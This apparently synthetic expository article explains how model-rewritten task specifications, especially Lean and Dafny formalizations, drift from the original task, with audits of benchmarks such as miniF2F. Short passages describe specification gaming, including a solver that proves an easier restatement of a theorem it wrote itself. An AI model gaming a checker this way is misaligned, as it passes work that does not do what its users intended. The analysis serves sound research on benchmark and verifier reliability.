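# Model-rewritten task specifications and changes in what counts as a correct solution

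## What it means to rewrite a task, and when a rewrite changes the right answer

A task specification states the starting facts, what to produce, and the conditions under which an answer is correct. Arithmetic word problems, theorems to prove, and instructions to a shopping assistant are all specifications. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now rewrite many of the specifications used to train and test other models. They paraphrase exam questions, add detail to short instructions, and translate English requirements into formal languages that a computer can check.

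The rewriter is the model that restates a task, the solver is the model that attempts it, and the checker is whatever decides pass or fail, such as a list of answers or a program that verifies proofs. A restated task can be fluent and even formally valid but still have different right answers from the original. If the rewriter drops a condition, solutions the author would have rejected now count as correct. If it adds one, it may rule out the solution the author wanted. A solver that receives only the restated task cannot detect either change.

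### From an author's intent to a verdict

A task can be ambiguous before any model rewrites it, because people write down less than they mean. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one programmer would keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4]. Another would remove 2 entirely because it occurs twice, and return [1,3,4]. Both readings fit the request. A rewriter that makes the request exact has to choose one, and a checker built from the exact version enforces that choice. If the person who wrote the request meant the other, a program that does what they wanted will fail. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

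An author writes a specification of what they want, a model rewrites it, and a checker based on the rewrite determines whether a solution is "correct". Part of what the author wanted can be lost at each step.

The most obvious reason to have a model do the rewriting anyway is cost. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that operates graphical interfaces and needed large numbers of practice tasks. These were expensive to write by hand because the instruction, starting set-up and automatic reward must all agree on where the task begins and when it is finished, so a generator writes them instead. For each task, the generator must produce a checker that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference finished state. This requirement catches gross errors, but a checker can meet it and still test for something other than what the instruction describes, so a separate stage looks for such mismatches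 and repairs them.

People also rewrite tasks because published test questions end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the question. The remaining reason is to make machine checking possible. A computer can run a test or verify a formal statement but can't run an English sentence, and models have become good enough at translation to produce formal statements in bulk.

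### What does the checking

The simplest checker is an answer key, which stores the right answer to each question. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on mathematics and logic problems by extracting each model's final answer and comparing it with the key. For programming problems, it used test suites, which are sets of chosen inputs with expected results. The grader runs the model's program on these inputs and counts a crash or a timeout as a failure. Tests need few resources and work in any programming language, but they cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, a model can therefore pass every test and still be wrong on the inputs the tests omit.

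A contract is a formal statement of what a program may assume about its input (the precondition) and what it must guarantee about its output (the postcondition). In Dafny, a programming language built for writing and checking contracts, the keyword `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every input that satisfies the precondition.

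A proof that a program meets its contract is useful only if the contract captures the English requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a contract for sorting a list that guarantees only that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that contract, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The contract should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but the verifier cannot detect this omission because it never receives the English requirement. Amster and colleagues also assembled 182 Dafny examples from an existing collection in which the contract and the English disagree. All 182 verify, so verification alone would have caught none of these cases. The figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs, because the collection's designers required every example to verify.

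For mathematics, the usual checker is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof of a formally stated theorem. Lean is the one that comes up most often in work on AI and mathematics. Its reference manual describes a small kernel that only checks proofs, so bugs in the automation built on top of it do not let a false proof through. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* adds that Lean cannot establish whether the statement proved is the one anyone intended.

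These checkers also steer training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task and an automatic checker scores the attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name, using a verification function where earlier methods used a second model trained to predict human preferences. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several candidate solutions to a question, the checker returns 1 or 0 for each, and a parameter update makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. The model therefore learns, in effect, to produce whatever the checker accepts. The method is cheap because no person looks at individual answers.

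### Acceptance sets

The acceptance set of a specification s, written A(s), is the set of all solutions that are correct under s. The idea is old in software engineering. Lecture slides from the University of Washington put it as "a specification denotes a set of procedures". *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related set, the input–output pairs that a specification admits. For an ordinary programming task, a program belongs to the acceptance set when every input–output pair it produces is admitted.

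Let s' be a rewrite of a task specification s, and let A(s) be the set of correct solutions under s. The rewrite has drifted if A(s') and A(s) differ. It is too weak if A(s') contains solutions outside A(s), and too strong if A(s) contains solutions outside A(s'). A rewrite can be both too weak and too strong.

The original specification in this example, "returns a non-negative integer ≥ its argument", comes from the Washington slides. The example ignores integer overflow, so returning the absolute value of the argument is one correct solution. The first three rewrites in the table also come from the slides, and the last two take the same idea to its extremes.

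| Rewrite | Accepts, though the original does not | Rejects, though the original does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| an integer ≥ the argument | the argument itself (−5 for −5) | nothing | too weak |
| always the largest integer the machine can hold | nothing | the absolute value | too strong |
| the argument plus one | the argument plus one (−4 for −5) | the absolute value | both |
| any integer at all | always −1, for instance | nothing | vacuous |
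| an integer both above and below the argument | nothing | every correct solution | impossible |

In the third row, "the argument plus one" is a narrower version of "at least the argument" only when the argument is positive. A rewriter that considered only positive numbers would miss that this fails for negative ones.

A vacuous statement holds for a trivial reason and so rules nothing out. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example in Dafny, the postcondition `ensures true`, which every program meets. A specification that no program can meet has an empty acceptance set. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build games from design documents, has admission rules to keep such documents out. If two requirements contradict each other, any implementation may have to violate one of them, and a low score is then weak evidence about the agent. Vacuous and impossible tasks are easy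 to spot from pass rates, because everybody passes or nobody does, but ordinary drift is harder to spot because it leaves the pass rate somewhere in the middle, where it looks normal.

Dai and colleagues document a case of ordinary drift. The task was to return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the element before it, or −1 if there is no such index. They asked a model, Qwen3.6-Flash, to translate this into a logical formula 30 times. Five of the formulas were correct. Eight were too weak in the same way, accepting −1 as well as the right index when such an index existed. For the list [6,0,1,2,3], the answer should be 1, counting positions from 0, but these formulas would also accept a buggy program that returns −1. Dai and colleagues also show a formula that is too strong. It requires the returned number to be an index where the list descends, so it rejects −1 even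 when the list never descends and −1 is the right answer.

The literature uses the standard names for these two failures in opposite senses, so "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if everything it admits is intended, so an unsound one is too weak. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations, so an unsound one is too strong. *SpecRL* uses the term as Lahiri does, but measures the specification against an existing program rather than anyone's intent.

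When the original is in ordinary language, a computer cannot look up A(s). Dai and colleagues stipulate that an ambiguous text has the acceptance set its user had in mind. For mathematics, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, instead imagine a probability distribution over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the sentence. They call a translation faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all of that distribution by weight. This definition suits mathematics, where many formalizations look different but mean the same thing. It is less useful for "remove duplicates", where competent readers split between two meanings and any exact rewrite has to drop one of them. The rewriter has then made a decision that the author left open, and whether the result counts as drift depends on what the author would have said if asked.

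### Why an extra assumption makes a theorem weaker

For theorems the direction of drift often confuses people, since adding something to a statement sounds like making it stronger. Consider the extreme value theorem from first-year calculus: every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval attains a maximum. Suppose a rewriter adds the assumption that the function is increasing. The proof is now one line, because the maximum is at the right-hand end. Any argument for the original theorem also proves the new one, since increasing functions are among the functions it covers. The one-line argument, however, proves nothing about functions that go up and down. The new statement therefore accepts every argument that the old one accepted and some more besides, which is what "too weak" means. (A Lean proof belongs to one exact statement, so for theorems it is better to think of the members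 of an acceptance set as arguments than as files.)

If a further assumption is added, that the function is also strictly decreasing, no function qualifies and the theorem is vacuous. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, including a false one, and Lean will accept the proof. Removing an assumption makes the theorem stronger, which can make it false. Without the word "closed", the theorem is false and has no correct proof, because on the open interval between 0 and 1 the function f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches a maximum.

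The same rule applies to contracts. Slides from Williams College (2020) list two main ways to weaken a program's specification: guarantee less in the postcondition, or require more of the caller in the precondition. Replacing "returns the smallest index of the key" with "returns an index of the key" guarantees less. If the original precondition only excluded the origin, limiting points to the first quadrant requires more of the caller, and a program that crashes on negative coordinates becomes acceptable. The effect of an added condition therefore depends on where the rewriter adds it, because a condition on the input makes the task easier to satisfy and a condition on the output makes it harder.

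In a pilot sample of 400 formalized mathematical statements from a strong translating model, Mohammad and Sheikh found that four classes of fault covered 94% of the drifted statements that human labellers identified. To imitate such faults, they make alterations such as dropping a stated assumption or swapping the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". Swapping them turns "for every number there is a larger one", which is true, into "there is a number larger than every number", which is false. Mohammad and Sheikh also point out that a statement stronger than the original implies everything the original implies, so checking only that the expected consequences follow will miss every rewrite that is too strong. Checking only for excess strength will miss rewrites that are too weak.

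### A harder task is not the same as a different one

Drift is a change in which answers are right. A rewrite can also change a task's difficulty, or how likely a solver is to find a right answer, without changing the set of accepted answers. Zhang and colleagues show a logic problem in which GPT-4o-mini called an invalid argument "valid" when given the original wording, but answered "invalid" after a rewriter restated the premises as explicit symbols, even though the correct answer was the same for both wordings. Zhang and colleagues use only rewrites that, among other conditions, keep the problem's constraints and its set of correct answers, so that a change in accuracy cannot come from a change in the task.

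A rewrite that changes a task's meaning often changes its difficulty too. In the extreme value theorem example, the added assumption changed the statement and made the proof trivial. But a higher pass rate after rewriting is not by itself evidence that the meaning changed. A steady pass rate is not evidence that the rewrite was faithful either, since a solver may fail a few tasks that now require more than the original and pass as many that now require less.

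Under this definition, even correcting a mistake in the original counts as drift. Researchers who need faithful paraphrases take the same strict view. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) instructs its paraphrasing model not to weaken, strengthen or generalize anything, and to preserve the original even where it is wrong. A model allowed to correct errors could also change things that were right.

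### The pillow on Taobao

One published example shows how much a short rewrite can change a task. In *Beyond Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present MOBIMEM, a memory system for agents that carry out tasks on a phone. To test it, they needed a history of realistic requests from invented users, so they generated requests from templates and had a language model reword them. One template request was to search for a pillow on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and "choose domestic brand and lowest price". In the reworded version, the customer wants an affordable pillow for around 100 yuan, preferably memory foam from a domestic brand, and would also like it in beige with next-day delivery.

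Suppose the cheapest domestic-brand pillow on the site is white, filled with polyester, costs 19 yuan and takes four days to arrive. It is exactly what the original request calls for, but an assistant that chose it would fail the rewrite on colour, filling and delivery. A beige memory-foam pillow from a domestic brand, at 95 yuan with next-day delivery, would satisfy the rewrite but fail the original request, because a cheaper domestic pillow is available. The rewrite is both too strong and too weak, since it adds requirements the original lacks and omits the requirement that the pillow be the cheapest.

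That verdict depends on treating every wish as a condition. Most of the additions are phrased as preferences, so a lenient grader could accept the white pillow as affordable and within budget. The rewrite would still be too weak, because it changes "lowest price" to "affordable", which many pillows are, and turns "domestic brand" from a requirement into a preference, so even a foreign pillow might pass. A softened condition is easier to overlook than a deleted one because all the original words still seem to be present.

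These changes were deliberate. The rewriter received a summary of the user's profile along with the template request, and Liu and colleagues wanted it to add contextual details that would make the request sound authentic. An agent is meant to learn a user's tastes from the reworded requests, so a request that mentions beige is more useful than one that does not. Drift is a difference between two specifications, and a designer may intend it. It would cause harm if someone later graded purchases against the reworded request as though it were the original.

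### Drift and specification gaming

A gap in a specification can lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their example, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the red block upside down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar working definition, under which an action counts as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

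Drift exists in the texts before any solver sees them, whereas gaming is something a solver does. A rewrite that is too weak accepts solutions the original task would reject, and a solver that searches hard, or that trains against the rewrite, is likely to find one. The solver need not be looking for a loophole, because the unwanted solution is correct under the rewritten text, which may be all the solver has.

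### Who writes what

The effect of drift depends on which parts of the task the rewriter changes. In one common arrangement, a model writes the checker from the text, turning an English requirement into a contract or a textbook theorem into a Lean statement. Drift then changes which solutions pass. If the new contract or statement is too weak, wrong solutions pass, and the record of passes doesn't show the error. Amster and colleagues' sorting contract and the automatically built tasks for *UI-Mate* are both examples of this arrangement.

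In other work, the task text changes but the checker does not. Zhang and colleagues give their rewriter only the problem statement, without the answer or the tests, and check solutions to the rewritten problem against the original answer key or test suite. The rewritten statement may therefore omit something the checker still requires. For example, if a programming problem asks for a sorted list without repeats and the paraphrase drops "without repeats", a solver that follows the paraphrase will fail the tests, and the failure will look like incompetence. Errors of this sort tend to make models appear worse than they are, whereas a checker that is too weak makes them appear better.

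Rewriting a task is most obviously hazardous when the solver writes the statement it will be judged by. A model that has to formalize a theorem and then prove its own formalization can succeed by proving the theorem or by writing down an easier one. Developers know this, and the instructions in *AIProver* (2026) forbid the model from weakening the statement, adding assumptions that make it trivial, or swapping it for something easier to prove. The model in that system writes the statement but does not have to prove it, so it has less to gain from an easy version than a model that does both.

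An instruction is a weak safeguard when the stakes are high. For cases such as proof competitions with large prizes or AI systems that nobody has reason to trust, the Lean Language Reference recommends keeping the theorem statement separate from the solver's work. Someone writes the statement in a trusted environment, in a file without proofs. The solver submits proofs in another file, and a tool called comparator checks that the statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they rely on. This prevents the solver from changing the question, but the original statement could still be wrong, and the Lean Language Reference lists human error in that file among the remaining risks.

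## Translating mathematics into formal statements

Someone has to write the trusted statement before anyone can prove it. A mathematician can do this by hand for a few theorems, but training and testing a prover takes thousands, and developers increasingly have a model write the statements. In autoformalization, a model translates ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. It can translate proofs as well as statements, but the statement matters more for drift because it determines what any later proof shows.

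### From a word problem to a Lean theorem

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, trained a translating model and wrote out the steps they wanted it to follow. In one of their examples, Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, sold only in dozens at $7.49 a dozen, and must find the lowest possible cost. The answer is $344.54, the price of 46 dozen.

A Lean theorem has to state a claim, so Wu and colleagues turn questions into claims by appending the answer to the text. For example, "find the minimum" becomes "show that the minimum is 344.54". The solver then only has to justify the number, which is less work than finding it.

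The translator next restates the problem and works out its logical structure. "The minimum is 344.54" means that some permitted order costs exactly that much and that no permitted order costs less. The translator then chooses objects and gives each a type. For example, the number of dozens is a natural number and the bill is a real number. The translator must write these types out in Lean, although English readers infer them without noticing.

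The next step is to search mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, for definitions. The donut problem needs `IsLeast`, which means that a number belongs to a set and that no member of the set is smaller. A correct translation states that 344.54 is the least element of the set of all x for which some natural number n satisfies x = 7.49n and 12n ≥ 550. Claude 4 instead called `Nat.ceil_div`, a function that does not exist in Lean 4, so its translation failed to compile.

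Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model that specializes in translation, made a different mistake. It defined n as a number of donuts, divisible by 12 and at least 550, but priced each donut at 7.49 dollars. The smallest possible bill is then 4,134.48 dollars, so the claimed answer is false and no prover could prove it. Lean rejected this version only because the model had not declared the bill as a real number. With that declaration, the statement would have compiled despite the wrong price.

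### What compiling checks

When Lean compiles a theorem statement, it checks that every name refers to something and that the types fit together. A statement can pass both checks and still mistranslate the original theorem.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALRX*, tested this on a large scale, though that wasn't their main purpose. They collected 17,825 pairs of English and Lean statements that matched, and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors of specified kinds in the Lean half. Of roughly 70,000 deliberately wrong statements, about 56,000 compiled. Mohammad and Sheikh got a similar result with errors that they introduced by fixed rules. Compilation exposed 11.4% of the altered statements. It did best on faults in the types, where it caught 31%, and caught no more than 7% in any other class. (Their abstract gives 41.2% for this check, but the results table assigns that figure to another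 one, which asks whether a prover can prove the statement.)

Compile rate can be a poor guide to which translator is better. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, gave several models 200 university physics problems to translate. Kimina-Autoformalizer's statements compiled 51.5% of the time, but a judging model found that only 10.5% of them preserved the logic of the original. GPT-5.1's statements compiled 14.5% of the time, and the same judge found that 76.5% preserved the logic. Across all the methods, the correlation between compiling and keeping the meaning was about zero. A second, stricter judge also scored GPT-5.1 higher, but the gap was much smaller, at 28% to 14.5%. Simple statements are easier to compile than complicated ones, so a translator that writes simple statements about hard physics will often produce statements that compile.

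### The extreme value theorem in three versions

Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate the problem with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. A faithful Lean version looks like this:

```
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
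    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The round brackets hold the assumptions. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof.

The English statement that a continuous function on a compact set K attains a maximum leaves out the assumption that K is nonempty, which mathematicians take for granted. In mathlib the empty set counts as compact and every function is continuous on it, but it has no point where a maximum could occur. A word-for-word translation is therefore false, and a faithful one has to add the assumption `K.Nonempty`. But added assumptions often make a theorem too weak, and a translator can only tell whether one belongs by knowing what the author meant.

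The third version keeps all the assumptions but swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion, giving `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This means that for every point y in K there is some point x in K where the function is at least as large. Choosing x = y proves it, since f(y) ≤ f(y). The proof works for any function on any set, so it needs neither compactness nor continuity. The statement no longer means that f has a maximum on K.

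All three versions compile. A prover will fail on the second, which at least gives someone a reason to look at it, but it will prove the third at once. Mohammad and Sheikh expect the third kind of error to be the most common in practice because the statement stays provable. That is a good reason to expect such errors to survive in a dataset, but less clearly a reason for translators to make them more often.

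### When the library's definition is not the textbook's

Lean's functions must return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which ordinary mathematics has none. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so for them 3 − 5 = 0. Division by zero also gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. These conventions simplify proofs, but a formula copied symbol by symbol from a textbook may compute something different in Lean.

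Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem is to show that the set M of all numbers a² + 1 lies inside the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ...}, so the claim is true. The Lean version declares everything as a natural number. When b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b is negative, so Lean replaces it with 0 and the formula gives 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, ...}, which lacks the 2 in M, so the claim is now false and the reverse, that N lies inside M, is true. Declaring the variables as integers would repair the statement.

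Truncated subtraction can also make a problem trivial. If the task is to prove that a difference is never negative, declaring that difference as a natural number makes the statement true by definition.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes a subtler case. The problem supposes that a real number r satisfies r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The person who formalized it used Mathlib's real power function, which looks right but follows a more general definition than the one taught at school. It returns 1 for the cube root of −8 instead of −2. As a result, a negative r can satisfy the premise and violate the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues proved the counterexample in Lean.

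Choosing too general a structure has similar consequences. One translation in Mohammad and Sheikh's tests stated "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" for monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. This changes what can be proved, because the monoid version is false. For example, the map from the natural numbers under addition to the truth values under "or" that sends 0 to "false" and every other number to "true" is a homomorphism. Only 0 goes to the identity, "false", but 1 and 2 both go to "true", so the map is not injective. Mohammad and Sheikh class the change as a difference of convention that does not affect what can be proved, and they rely on a separate test of the statement's structure to flag it.

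### Kinds of error and what they do to a problem

Wang and colleagues built their list of error types by reading about 2,000 mismatched pairs, some written by human formalizers and some by models. The list has 28 categories in three groups. Semantic errors change the mathematical content, constraint errors change the conditions under which it holds, and implementation errors come from the way Lean computes. The table lists the ten families that the 28 categories fall into. Its last column follows from the logic of each change, and the direction often depends on whether the translator dropped or added something.

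| Family | Typical fault | Usual effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic: logical structure | swapped quantifiers, wrong connective, claim too strong or too weak | trivial or false, depending on the swap |
| Semantic: objects | wrong type, function, exponent or index | usually unprovable, because the stated answer no longer fits |
| Semantic: concepts | a bound in place of a maximum, mishandled infinity | easier for a bound, otherwise often unprovable |
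| Constraint: variables | missing or extra limits on a variable | harder or false if missing, easier if extra |
| Constraint: ranges | a sum or product that starts or ends in the wrong place | usually unprovable |
| Constraint: premises | missing, extra or wrong assumptions | harder or false if missing, easier or vacuous if extra |
| Constraint: conclusion | part of the goal missing or altered | easier if missing, often unprovable if altered |
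| Constraint: helper definitions | a wrong definition outside the theorem | any of these |
| Implementation: truncation | 3 − 5 = 0, whole-number division | usually unprovable, sometimes trivial |
| Implementation: precedence | Lean groups the symbols differently from the textbook | usually unprovable |

The shares of these classes in Wang and colleagues' dataset are weak evidence of how often each occurs naturally, because a model inserted the errors from a list. Wu and colleagues studied errors that models made unprompted. Two Lean experts read 100 model-written statements and described six common types of error, and GPT-4o then classified the errors in about 10,000 outputs from two translators.

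Three of the six types arise before any formal language is involved. The model may misunderstand the problem, as with the price per donut, and this tends to make the statement unprovable. It may omit or add a mathematical object, such as the constant in an indefinite integral, which usually makes the claim false. It may also omit or add a condition or conclusion. For example, leaving out the question of when an inequality becomes an equality makes the problem easier.

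The other three errors arise during translation. A wrong Lean object, like the cube root above, usually makes the statement unprovable. A wrong logical structure, such as stating only one direction of an "if and only if", usually makes the statement easier to prove. A missing or mismatched type often stops the statement from compiling, which makes it the least dangerous of the six errors.

Kimina-Autoformalizer made both groups of errors more often than Wu and colleagues' model did. However, the experts' sample was small, and the larger count depends on GPT-4o. Its instructions listed the same six types as examples, which may partly explain why it found them.

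Mohammad and Sheikh estimated how often a fault makes a statement unprovable by giving an automatic prover a limited time to try each altered statement. The prover failed on 62% of statements with faults in their assumptions, 46% of those with altered quantifiers and 18% of those with altered types. It failed on only 3% of faithful statements, so most of the failures on altered statements are probably due to the faults and not to a weak prover. The prover still proved more than a third of the statements with faulty assumptions and over half of those with altered quantifiers.

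Ammanamanchi and colleagues offer the simpler rule that omissions typically make a problem easier. This holds for an omitted conclusion but fails for an omitted assumption. In one of their own examples, a competition problem, the task is to prove that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane occupy at least 1,991 places. An early Lean version omitted the assumption that the points are distinct. The theorem is then false, because all 997 points could coincide and have only one midpoint.

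An omitted assumption can also be unnecessary. In another of their examples, the Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps leaves out the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the usual proof works without it in mathlib because the axiom of choice gives every subspace a complement. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise but still provable.

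### An audit of miniF2F

miniF2F is a collection of 488 problems, many of them from mathematics competitions, each with an English and a Lean statement. It has been one of the standard tests for automatic provers. Ospanov and colleagues compared every pair by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. They found 16 statements that nobody could prove, 88 that were simpler than the English version, and 81 that they call excessively simplified because the goal had changed substantially.

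The answer to one problem is 112, the largest value an expression can take. The original Lean statement requires a proof only that the expression is at most 112, not that it can equal 112, so the statement would also be true with 1,000 in place of 112. In another problem, the Lean statement includes the assumption that three denominators are nonzero, which contestants had to work out for themselves.

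Some of the verdicts are debatable. A problem about the distance between two intersections of a line and a parabola was formalized using four real numbers that satisfy the right equations. Ospanov and colleagues classed this statement as excessively simplified and restored the sets of points in the plane. Many mathematicians would consider the two versions the same problem, written with different amounts of formal detail.

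Statements that were too easy outnumbered impossible ones by about ten to one. Impossible statements may get repaired sooner, since people notice when no prover can solve a problem. Kimina-Prover's developers had already reported fixing five of the impossible statements.

To measure how this affects scores, Ospanov and colleagues tested the whole process starting from the English problem, as a contestant would. A translator had up to 128 attempts to state the problem in Lean, and a prover then had 32 attempts to prove that statement. Experts compared the proved theorem with the original problem. The separate published accuracies were about 97% for translation and 70% for proving, which would suggest that the two together solve around two thirds of the problems.

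With the best pair of models, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the test problems. Counting proofs of excessively simplified statements as failures lowered the score to 49.2%. (The abstract's figures of 36% and 40% are close to those of weaker provers in the same table.) On a repaired version of the benchmark, where the English and Lean statements match, the same pair scored 74.2% before this adjustment and 69.7% after it, which reduced the gap from 28 points to under 5. These were small models from 2025, and newer systems would surely score higher, so the gap is more informative than the scores.

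The 97% figure for the translator Herald overstated its accuracy, which explains part of the gap. That figure came from a judging model that compared a back-translation with the original. Lean experts accepted only about 66% of Herald's translations.

Repairing the statements also changed the results of provers that start from Lean. The strongest prover proved 42 of the 45 oversimplified test statements before the repair and 36 after it. An older one fell from 21 to 10. The strongest prover also proved nine of the 16 statements that had been impossible to prove before the repair.

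### Defects across five benchmarks

Reading thousands of statements by hand is impractical, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for possible errors. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b between natural numbers, for example, it tries to prove that b is never larger than a, and warns if it can't. Other checkers search for a counterexample to the theorem or for a contradiction among its assumptions.

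They ran these programs on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 entries in total, and got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of a defect. Neither number is an error rate, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so the same fault can appear several times, and many warnings concern safe expressions.

Exactly half of the 398 proven defects are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so an axiom in a problem file can let the solver assume something it was meant to prove. Another 79 defects are counterexamples, 55 of them in the full FormalMATH set. That set had 141 proven defects among its 5,560 problems, or about one in 40. The programs never compare the Lean with the English, so they would miss an error like the swapped quantifiers in the extreme value theorem, and the true number of unfaithful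 statements must be higher.

The checkers also found eight proven defects in each of the two manually corrected versions of miniF2F, three of them counterexamples. This is hard to reconcile with Ospanov and colleagues' report that every corrected statement has a proof that compiles. The two teams may have examined different releases.

A small slip can make a theorem vacuous. In a problem about an infinite repeating word, a translator tried to say that N is the shortest period by writing that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradict each other.

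The other problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits the requirement that n be positive. Mathlib gives zero an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. The omission made the assumption so strong that no sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuously true.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues then tested how such defects affect scores. They picked 20 unprovable problems from four datasets and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After correction, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the main defects were statements that were too weak, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. The same benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects on scores can partly cancel.

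### How often models drift

In their pilot sample of 400 outputs, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of the translator's statements in graduate-level analysis had drifted. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way if all 400 were analysis problems, and wider if only some were. In a separate set of 384 model-written statements, which two experts labelled independently, the rate was 19.4%. The similarity of the two rates is reassuring, but both come from one kind of translator working on advanced mathematics.

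Physics is harder to translate because mathlib has little direct support for vector calculus or for the notation of quantum mechanics. Meadows and colleagues had one physicist work with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for about a month until all 200 problems had Lean proofs that compiled. They then asked what Lean had verified in each case.

In more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics problems, the translation replaced physical objects with simpler ones. A quantum state is a vector in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but one translation represented it as a single complex number z. It also left out the integral that the problem was about, and the theorem that Lean checked was essentially z · z* = |z|², a basic fact about complex numbers.

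In about a quarter of the 200 problems, the translation assumed the physics that a solver would have to work out. One problem asks for the energy needed to bring a charge from far away, which a student would find by integrating along a path. The Lean version assumed the formula for the energy and left only a subtraction to prove, so Lean verified that x − 0 = x.

The other two patterns that Meadows and colleagues count as drift are less worrying. In about a third of the problems, the proof reached the same conclusion by a different route, which does not change the specification. In about a quarter, the Lean version stated assumptions that physicists leave unsaid, such as a denominator being nonzero, though only 2% of the problems had this pattern and no other. Like the nonempty set in the extreme value theorem, these assumptions can bring the formal statement closer to what the author meant.

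The judging model still rated 72% of the 200 statements as preserving the logic of the original. That figure is probably too high, since many of the quantum problems no longer contained any quantum mechanics.

### Human and model errors on the same problems

People wrote the original miniF2F statements, whereas Mohammad and Sheikh's pilot measures a model's errors. Comparing the two error rates directly would mix the effect of who wrote the statements with the effect of how difficult the material is. The five-benchmark audit has the same limitation. It found proven defects in about 2.5% of the entries in FormalMATH, which an automated pipeline produced, and in 1.3% of those in ProofNet, which people curated, but the two benchmarks contain different problems with different opportunities for arithmetic slips. Models and an expert wrote the physics statements together.

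Only the miniF2F audit allows a comparison on the same problems, since experts judged both the existing Lean statements and new translations by models. At first sight, the better model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, outperforms the human writers. Experts accepted about 89% of its statements, whereas 185 of the 488 human-written ones (38%) were impossible or simplified to some degree. The share is still 20% when counting only those that were impossible or excessively simplified.

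However, the two standards differed. In the full contest with Kimina-Autoformalizer as translator, 28% of test problems ended in a proof of an excessively simplified statement, which could not have happened if experts had rejected all such statements as translations. By the stricter standard, which rejects them, the model did worse than the human authors, who had excessively simplified 18% of the test set. But the model was translating English texts that people had written and sometimes simplified. With corrected texts its figure fell below 5%, so the English texts caused much of the excessive simplification.

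Two specialized translators, Kimina-Autoformalizer and Herald, did worse on the corrected problems than on the originals, while the general-purpose model o4-mini did better. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialized translators had seen the original benchmark in training, which may have raised their scores on it.

People and models can go wrong in different ways on the same problem. One problem is to find x given that √(x + √(x + √(x + ...))) = 9, and the answer is 72. The human-written Lean statement correctly defines the infinite expression as a limit but requires only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), one step short of the answer. The statement from o4-mini requires a proof that x = 72, but it assumes that the expression y satisfies y = √(x + y), so the prover can skip the argument about limits.

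One olympiad problem asks where an inequality holds, and its English text does not give the answer. Herald's translation included an upper bound of 11/2, which is wrong and makes the theorem false. The correct bound is 45/8, which o4-mini worked out and wrote into the statement. This left the prover with only half of the original task, proving the answer without having to find it.

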